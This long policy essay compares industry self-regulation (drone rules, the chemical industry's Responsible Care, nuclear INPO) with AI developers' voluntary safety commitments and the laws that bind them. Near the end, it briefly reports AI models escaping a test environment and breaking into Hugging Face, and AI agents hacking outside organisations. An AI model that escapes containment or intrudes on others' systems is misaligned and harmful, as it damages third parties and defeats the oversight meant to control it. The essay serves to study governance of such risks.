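In the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from making new rules for recreational model aircraft flown under the safety guidelines of a national "community-based organization", which in practice mostly meant the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA). The FAA could still act against anyone who endangered other aircraft. Model rocketry has never had a similar exemption, in which the government gave up its power to regulate because a private association had a code.

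Cheap drones undermined the arrangement within about three years. Electronics kept them steady, so a buyer could fly one over a town the day he opened the box, without an instructor, and might never learn that the AMA existed. Airline and other pilots reported hundreds of drone sightings in 2015. Many of these were probably not near misses, and some may not have been of drones, but officials could no longer assume that a hobbyist knew the rules.

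In December 2015 the FAA required owners of model aircraft and drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds to register before flying outdoors. It hoped to give every new owner some safety information and to trace those who misbehaved. John Taylor, a hobbyist, sued. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), a federal appeals court ruled that the 2012 law plainly prohibited the FAA from applying the rule to model aircraft. By then several hundred thousand hobbyists had registered, many more than the AMA had ever had as members at one time. Congress restored registration that December.

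In October 2018 Congress replaced the exemption with a law (49 USC 44809) that sets eight conditions for recreational flying. As the Academy of Model Aeronautics lists them, the flier must:

- fly only for recreation or education
- follow the safety guidelines of a community-based organisation, developed in coordination with the FAA
- keep the aircraft in sight, or have an observer beside him who can see it
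- give way to crewed aircraft
- get permission before flying in controlled airspace
- stay below 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace
- pass a safety test and carry proof of it
- register and mark the aircraft.

Fliers do not have to join the organisation whose guidelines they follow. The AMA's guidelines can therefore bind non-members, much as a state's fire code binds people outside the NAR. Anyone who does not meet the conditions comes under the FAA's stricter general rules for small drones, which require a remote pilot certificate.

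The FAA introduced the test in 2021 and began formally recognising organisations in 2022. Since March 2024 it has enforced a requirement that most registered drones broadcast their identity and position, except at approved flying fields. Congress amended the 2018 law in May 2024 but kept its basic structure.

This history shows that an association's safety code can lose influence over a hobby even when its members behave as well as before, because a new product lets people take part without meeting them. It is better evidence about what governments will tolerate than about injuries. It does not show that drone owners outside the AMA had more accidents per flight than members, or that registration made anyone safer. Drones also raised privacy and security concerns that have little to do with the AMA's code.

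Long before drones existed, far more people flew model rockets outside the hobby's organizations than within them, yet model rocketry did not follow the same course as model aircraft. The most likely reason is the difference in equipment. A small rocket motor burns for a second or two and the flier cannot steer the rocket afterwards, so a child who has never read the safety code can do only limited harm with it. A drone can stay up for 20 minutes and fly wherever its owner sends it, including toward an airport.

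## Studies of member-only codes in the chemical and nuclear industries

Researchers can compare members of an industrial code with non-members, which they can't do in rocketry, because some firms join and others in the same business stay out. They have most closely studied Responsible Care, a code the US chemical industry's trade association created in 1989. In its early years, members polluted no less than similar non-members, though they may have had fewer accidents.

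### Why a code attracts careless firms

Chemical companies share a reputation. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, other chemical companies' stock prices fell too. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which the percentage of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a firm that cleaned up its plants gained little credit for it.

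A shared reputation encourages free riding. Suppose one firm could spend $2 million on safety and raise the value of its industry's reputation by $20 million. A company with 30% of the industry would gain about $6 million and might pay for the work alone, but a company with 1% would gain $200,000 and would rather let somebody else pay. According to *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003), the companies that led Responsible Care tended to be large ones such as Dow and DuPont, and this difference in incentives helps explain why.

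A member firm can also tell a court that it followed accepted practice, and officials may trust it more. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that Responsible Care members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. These benefits matter most to the firms with the most to fear from inspectors and lawsuits, so a code that lets any firm join may attract the worst performers, a problem economists call adverse selection.

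An invented example shows how the incentives work. Dues are $1 million a year. The label is worth $5 million a year to a clean firm, which would need to spend $2 million to comply fully. It is worth $8 million to a dirty firm, which would need to spend $10 million. Each firm can stay out and gain nothing, or join and choose between:

gain from complying = value of label − dues − cost of complying

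gain from cheating = value of label − dues − (chance of detection × loss on expulsion)

Suppose auditors, if the code has them, catch half of the firms that cheat. A firm expelled quietly loses its label. If the association publishes the expulsion, the firm also loses $10 million in business and goodwill.

| Yearly gain, $ million | No audits | Audits, quiet expulsion | Audits, published expulsion |
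|---|---|---|---|
| Clean firm complies | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clean firm cheats | 4 | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| Dirty firm complies | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Dirty firm cheats | 7 | 3 | −2 |

Without audits, both firms join, neither complies, and the dirty firm gains more. Audits with quiet expulsion make the clean firm comply, but the dirty firm still joins and cheats, and its presence may ruin the label. If customers find out and the label's value to the clean firm halves to $2.5 million, the clean firm would lose $500,000 by complying but still gain $250,000 by cheating.

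Publishing expulsions keeps the dirty firm out but doesn't make it cleaner. The firm would join and comply only if the label were worth more than $11 million to it, or if the law made staying out expensive. A strictly enforced code can therefore end up with only members that were already fairly safe.

Trade associations also have few ways to penalize members. Antitrust law generally stops competitors from fining or boycotting one another, and a member that dislikes the pressure can resign.

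### Pollution under Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. Companies had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but the codes did not say how large the reduction should be. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

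Each company assessed itself every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Nash writes in *Industry Codes of Practice* (2002) that at first only a hired consultant knew how each member was doing. In 1996 the board began giving the names of slow members to one of its own committees, and some firms reportedly resigned under the pressure. The association said it had never expelled anyone.

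King and Lenox tested the programme using the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

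Dirtier firms were more likely to be members, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. Members cut their emissions no faster than non-members, and in some estimates more slowly. Members' slower progress was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a test that depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after Responsible Care began, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made members look dirtier than they were.

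Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies choose whether to join. If the firms that join are the ones that find pollution hardest to cut, the programme will look less effective than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade a company to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant under the programme even though nothing had changed in Louisiana.

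A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside it. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of reductions.

The exact figure may not be reliable. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and found no statistically significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2% cut to a 12% increase. The evidence that Responsible Care made pollution worse is therefore mixed, but neither version found that it reduced pollution.

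The programme did help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. A code can evidently protect its members' reputations without making them cleaner, so an industry's improved reputation is poor evidence that its code has changed what firms do.

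### Why accidents may have fallen

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result on safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They used data on 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%.

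That number should be treated with caution. Slides on Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* give raw rates of 1.59 accidents a year per 100 member plants and 1.12 per 100 others, so members had more accidents. The benefit appears only when members' accident rate is compared with the model's estimate of what it would have been outside the programme. That estimate is 4.31, nearly four times the rate at non-member plants. The result was also statistically significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. This smaller figure is more credible and would still be a meaningful improvement.

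Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the code reduced accidents but not pollution because companies already had an interest in preventing accidents. An explosion brings lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and workers want to avoid being hurt in one. Managers can prevent many accidents by paying attention, which the programme encouraged by making chief executives sign safety reports and answer to one another at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the law did not limit some of the pollutants, so a firm could keep releasing those at little cost.

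Rocketry is a favourable case for a voluntary safety code because fliers who stand too close to a faulty motor may be burned themselves, and they give up nothing by standing back.

### Outside auditors

The chemical industry changed its programme after the early criticism. In reply to King and Lenox, it said it had modernised its management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005 every member had to hire independent auditors to certify its management system, with the first audits to be completed by the end of 2007.

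*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members and non-members before and after the move to third-party certification, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) studied 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents. These results suggest that self-assessment was not the main weakness.

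One explanation is that the auditors checked management systems rather than emissions. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, explains that certification requires a company to have a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals but doesn't require any particular level of emissions. In the invented example, such an audit would catch firms with no paperwork but pass a firm with good paperwork and dirty plants.

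Another explanation is that by the time audits began, the law required many non-members to do much of what members had promised, so certification could make less difference. The draft cites an estimate that government rules covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

King is more hopeful. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he credits the industry with responding constructively and describes later research that found members were more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But he and his colleagues published that research in 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so it is not evidence of what certification achieved.

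### Codes that expelled members

Expulsion has a somewhat better record than certification. Lenox describes a 2003 study he published with Nash that compared four trade-association codes using more than 4,000 firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one programme, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting dirty firms had a history of expelling non-compliant members. Lenox treats expulsion as a likely but unproven explanation, and four programmes are too few to rule out other differences between them. The finding also concerns which firms joined, not whether joining changed their behaviour.

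Chemical distributors, which store and deliver chemicals, had one of the stricter codes. Their association expelled three firms in 1995 for refusing to take part in a review of their written policies, and later expelled nine more for refusing on-site audits. It would not publish the firms' names, so these expulsions were quiet, like those in the invented example.

According to Nash, the distributors accepted this discipline because their suppliers demanded it. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check how distributors handled their products. Each manufacturer had its own audit, so a single common audit was less trouble. Some manufacturers thought the common audit was too weak for the most hazardous chemicals, because it confirmed only that a distributor had a written procedure for unloading a truck. A group of 18 manufacturers therefore paid for inspections of how workers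 actually unloaded the trucks.

Nash concludes that codes may work best when large companies enforce them on their trading partners. A manufacturer can stop doing business with a careless distributor, whereas a trade association that expels a member loses that member's dues. But she had no data on whether the distributors' code reduced spills or emissions, and called for studies to find out.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

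Nuclear power is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Joseph Rees studied INPO in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the companies' shared risk that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

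INPO sends a team to inspect each plant about every two years. The team includes staff from other companies' plants, who know what good practice looks like and watch the operators at work, so a company has little chance of hiding bad practice for long. INPO then rates the plant and reveals the ratings to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where a poor rating is embarrassing. The utilities' mutual insurer also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums, so bad practice can cost a company money even if nothing goes wrong.

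The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal regulator, can also close a plant. King and Lenox write that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and that the NRC then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. They use Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

Peer pressure from INPO had little effect at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose management it had criticised for years. The owner made major changes only after the commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant in March 1987.

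INPO's critics object to its secrecy. The public would suffer from a nuclear accident but can't read the inspection reports. A project of the consumer group Public Citizen sued for reports that INPO had given the commission. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the commission to withhold them, partly because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. INPO's defenders reply that plant staff speak more frankly when their words won't be published. That may be right, but outsiders have to take the quality of the inspections on trust. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had built up over several years, and neither INPO nor the commission had stopped it.

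King and Lenox report that Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But every US nuclear operator belongs to it, so there are no non-members for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is a common problem when nearly all the firms in an industry adopt a code at once. Federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island, which could explain any improvement. The evidence for INPO is more favourable than that for Responsible Care, but it comes from a weaker test.

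Nuclear power was also unusually well suited to self-regulation. There were few companies, and because government regulation limited competition between them, a utility lost little by helping another run its reactor safely.

### Applying the findings to AI

After the BP oil spill of 2010, a national commission recommended that the drilling industry adopt self-regulation modelled on Responsible Care. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that nobody had yet shown that the programme, or any similar one, reduced accidents. Such evidence now exists, so a proposal to copy an industrial code for AI should meet a higher standard than the commission's did.

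*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws its precedents from nuclear power and aviation. Each industry has a federal regulator that can stop operations, so they are better precedents for combining an industry body with a regulator than for relying on an industry body alone.

A distinction like the one between accidents and pollution may matter just as much for AI. A developer has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its model, or to stop the model from deleting a customer's files. It has less reason to spend money preventing harm to strangers, such as the victims of a hacker who uses the model. If AI developers respond as chemical companies did, a voluntary code will do more to prevent harm to developers and their customers than harm to strangers.

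That prediction would be hard to test. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because federal law made factories report their emissions, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. A similar study of AI would need data on the harm caused by each developer's models, including those of developers that hadn't signed a code, and would have far fewer companies to compare.

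### How the NAR compares

King lists three conditions for effective self-regulation: a direct penalty for firms that break the rules, impartial checks on compliance, and a way to revise the rules. The research on certification suggests that the checks must also cover what members do, not just what they have written down. The NAR meets these conditions better than early Responsible Care did, at least at organised launches, where a range safety officer inspects the rocket itself and can refuse the flight on the spot. The officer is usually a fellow hobbyist and so not fully independent, but he may also be at risk if the rocket malfunctions.

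The NAR also seems to have avoided adverse selection. A careless flier gains little from joining, since shops will sell him model rocket motors anyway and a breach of the code voids the insurance. Pearson and others who wanted to ignore the code's weight limits ended up outside the association. Chemical companies with poor records had no such reason to leave Responsible Care.

The rocket safety code is also easy to follow. The dirty firm in the example would have to spend more on compliance than its label was worth, whereas a rocket flier mostly has to stand back and wait for the wind to drop. A small penalty can be enough when compliance is this easy, and many people will comply without one.

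The National Association of Rocketry (NAR) faced the threat of stricter regulation from fire officials in the 1960s, much as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later did from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But INPO's members ran all the country's nuclear plants, while few people who fly model rockets belong to the NAR, so the NAR could not have satisfied the fire officials by disciplining its members alone.

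## What AI developers have promised and what binds them

When AI developers began making joint safety promises in 2023, no regulator backed them as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed INPO. California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, and the European Union can order a model off the market, but most of the joint promises still have no enforcer.

### Promises made to governments

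In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made promises to President Biden. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy a model), make it easier for outsiders to report flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and publish their systems' limitations.

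The promises set no standard for passing and hardly any deadlines. A company that ran one weak test before a release could say it had done what it promised. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some of the promises called for outside oversight but didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The administration pledged to "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", which is about as close as the document comes to enforcement. A company that refused to sign lost only some goodwill.

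The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are more demanding. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including all seven White House companies, xAI, Samsung, Mistral AI, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The UK government's page of the same title (2024) records that more had joined by February 2025. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, was not among the original signatories.

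Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That is a strong promise, but the company controls every step leading up to it. It chooses the threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether its model has reached it and whether the safeguards are good enough. Its approach "may evolve in the future", provided the company publishes its reasons. The company must also explain how outsiders are involved in checking its work, "if at all", so it could comply by saying that no outsiders are involved. The text has no procedure for complaints or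 expulsion, and a company can leave without giving notice.

The newest joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by the company's board.

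Supporters called the accord "morally binding", a phrase that Webindia123 repeats in *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legal duties. Basu summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The external audits could still be a real advance on 2023, but as in the chemical industry, much depends on what the auditors are allowed to inspect. The White House is considering whether to turn the accord into regulation.

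### Membership of the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the AI industry's closest equivalent to the NAR, but it picks its members. The Forum's *Membership* criteria require a company to show that it can build frontier models, that it has published guidelines for managing their risks, and that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. The company must also take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years.

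A company has to be near the front of the field to qualify for the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. This requirement excludes most of the world's AI developers, including some whose models could do serious harm.

Screening applicants should help with adverse selection, since a company with no safety process cannot join to benefit from the other members' reputation. It does less to stop members from becoming careless later. The published criteria include no inspections and no penalty for a member that weakens its guidelines. The Forum could presumably ask such a member to leave, but the member would keep its models and customers.

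### The EU's code of practice

Signing the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the AI Act imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whether or not it signs. Signing the code is one way for a company to show that it meets those duties.

The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security is for the few whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Signatories to that chapter agree to write a safety framework, follow it, and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules for these models.

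The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. TechInformed counted more than 25 signatories soon after the code opened, so a few are probably no longer on the list. None of the early signatories was Chinese.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. In Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025), its global affairs chief complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI signed only the safety chapter. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) explains that companies that decline give up the legal certainty of signing. xAI therefore has to show in another way that it complies with the law on transparency and copyright.

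A company that refuses to sign the code faces mostly extra paperwork and regulatory attention. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office expects non-signatories to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. With signatories, the Commission concentrates on whether they are following the code, and it promised to treat those that could not implement everything at once as acting in good faith.

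A signatory can withdraw at any time, but it would then be in Meta's position, still subject to the Act and probably watched more closely. Free riding is therefore much harder than under the Seoul commitments. Of the AI commitments, this one most resembles rocketry's safety code in a state with a fire code, because the law also covers those who never signed.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

The developers' own frameworks contain more detail than any joint promise, and several of them depend on what competitors do.

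Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally". The goals in its safety roadmap are not "hard commitments" either, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress toward them publicly.

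Anthropic's recommendations for the industry can be much stricter than what it promises to do on its own. One threshold is a model that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such models with safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, which would probably require level four on RAND's five-level security scale. Its own promise is to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more types of use, and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. It also commits to following the industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

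OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and the lack of comparable safeguards, and judge that relaxing its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

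The February 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was looser. It let the company's adoption of the protocols depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones, without an equivalent list of conditions. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of the same month set its thresholds according to whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous model might stay below the threshold if people could already do the same harm with someone else's model.

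xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 used test scores instead. One condition for release was that a model should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. An outsider can check a numerical limit, which is an advantage over most of the other frameworks, but a model that lies 49% of the time would pass this one.

A serious argument for conditional safeguards is that if a hacker can get the same help from a rival's model, a company that blocks the request may lose customers without preventing the attack. But conditional safeguards can also let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Suppose three companies rate their safeguards at ten on some scale, and a fourth, which has signed nothing, releases a model with safeguards of three. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the others could drop to just above three if they judged that this added little risk.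 Even if each company were right about the risk it added, the public would have lost three well-protected models.

### How Anthropic changed its main promise

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. This meant Anthropic would have to stop if its safety work fell behind, whatever its rivals did.

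On 24 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which replaced that commitment with the two lists. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

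Anthropic's old promise was less absolute than the new policy implies. Earlier versions had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, people disagreed over whether such commitments had ever implied that one company would pause alone. But the footnote was an exception for an emergency, while the new policy starts from the assumption that a company cannot bind itself.

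In return, Anthropic now has to publish risk reports, in which it assesses the danger from its models and argues that the benefits justify that danger. It also promises review by at least one disinterested outside expert for its highest capability threshold, where AI can do the work of Anthropic's whole research staff or doubles the pace of AI progress.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, found the reports and roadmaps useful but still largely reliant on the company's own account. It warned that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. That seems right, but it is an awkward defence of voluntary standards, because it implies that Anthropic could not be expected to keep the industry's strongest promise under competition.

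Four more versions of the policy followed in the next five months, and Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026. Frequent revision makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies so that readers can find the edits. But a customer or an official who relied on the text in January could find a different promise by March.

A company can also do more than it has promised. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). No joint commitment required the pause or prevents Anthropic from ending it.

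### Laws that make a company keep its word

California's SB 53 goes furthest in making a company's own safety commitments legally binding. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that violates its framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks and protects employees who report the risks.

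New York's RAISE Act is similar. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the state has already opened registration for the developers the act will cover. The EU's rules are broader and its fines are far larger.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
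| Main duties apply to | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with yearly revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with yearly revenue over $500 million | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
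| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines in the two states are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's yearly revenue. In Europe, a developer with yearly revenue of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion. The state laws may still have some effect through lawsuits and embarrassment, since a finding that a company broke its own safety rules would help anyone suing it for harm.

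SB 53 requires a developer to describe its safety thresholds and safeguards but lets the developer choose them, with no minimum level of safety. The developer can also change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. A developer therefore takes on more legal risk when it promises more, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

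A developer can also keep its legal and voluntary promises in different documents. Anthropic states in its policy that it handles requirements such as SB 53's in "separate compliance frameworks". A company that breaches its voluntary policy therefore does not automatically breach the framework that California enforces. It might still face a claim if it misled people about what it was doing, but such a claim is harder to bring than one for breaking a written rule.

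Illinois has gone beyond requiring publication. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. Audits address the main weakness of self-reporting, but an auditor who can only check a company against its own framework cannot make an undemanding framework safer.

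### Enforcement in Europe

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that the requests showed the office now expected companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

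It may not have enough staff to use these powers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They have to examine the products of companies that each employ thousands.

Their first big case soon came from OpenAI, which confirmed in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*,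 notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. The doubt probably comes from an exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when the model reached somebody else's computers. If it loses that argument, the EU's strongest powers will not apply to some of the most worrying accidents so far.

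### Private evaluators and a self-regulatory body

Several proposals would have private bodies, backed by a government, check developers. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* proposes that governments set the safety results they want, license private regulators to achieve them, and require every developer to hire one. Private regulators could pay for expertise that a ministry can't afford, and would compete to find cheaper ways of reaching the target. Developers might hire whichever regulator was most lenient, so the government would have to measure results and withdraw licences from regulators that fell short.

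A 2025 California bill, SB 813, took a more voluntary approach. The attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and under the original bill, certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm, which would have given them a reason to join. But a developer that thought a lawsuit unlikely could have ignored the scheme, and if the certifiers were careless, people with good claims could have found it harder to win.

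The securities industry has a stronger model. Federal law requires most US brokers that deal with the public to join a self-regulatory body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine its members or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it and approves its rules. If an AI body were built this way, every major AI company would have to join, and expulsion would be a severe penalty. Only Congress could impose that requirement, because AI companies cannot compel their rivals to join.

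Anthropic's own policy says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whether those developers' safety arguments are adequate. It mentions independent bodies that enforce standards by voluntary means only as something that might help in the shorter run.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and a way to control the overall pace of development. The evaluators would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some such evaluators, and Amodei writes that the White House accord encourages similar steps across the industry.

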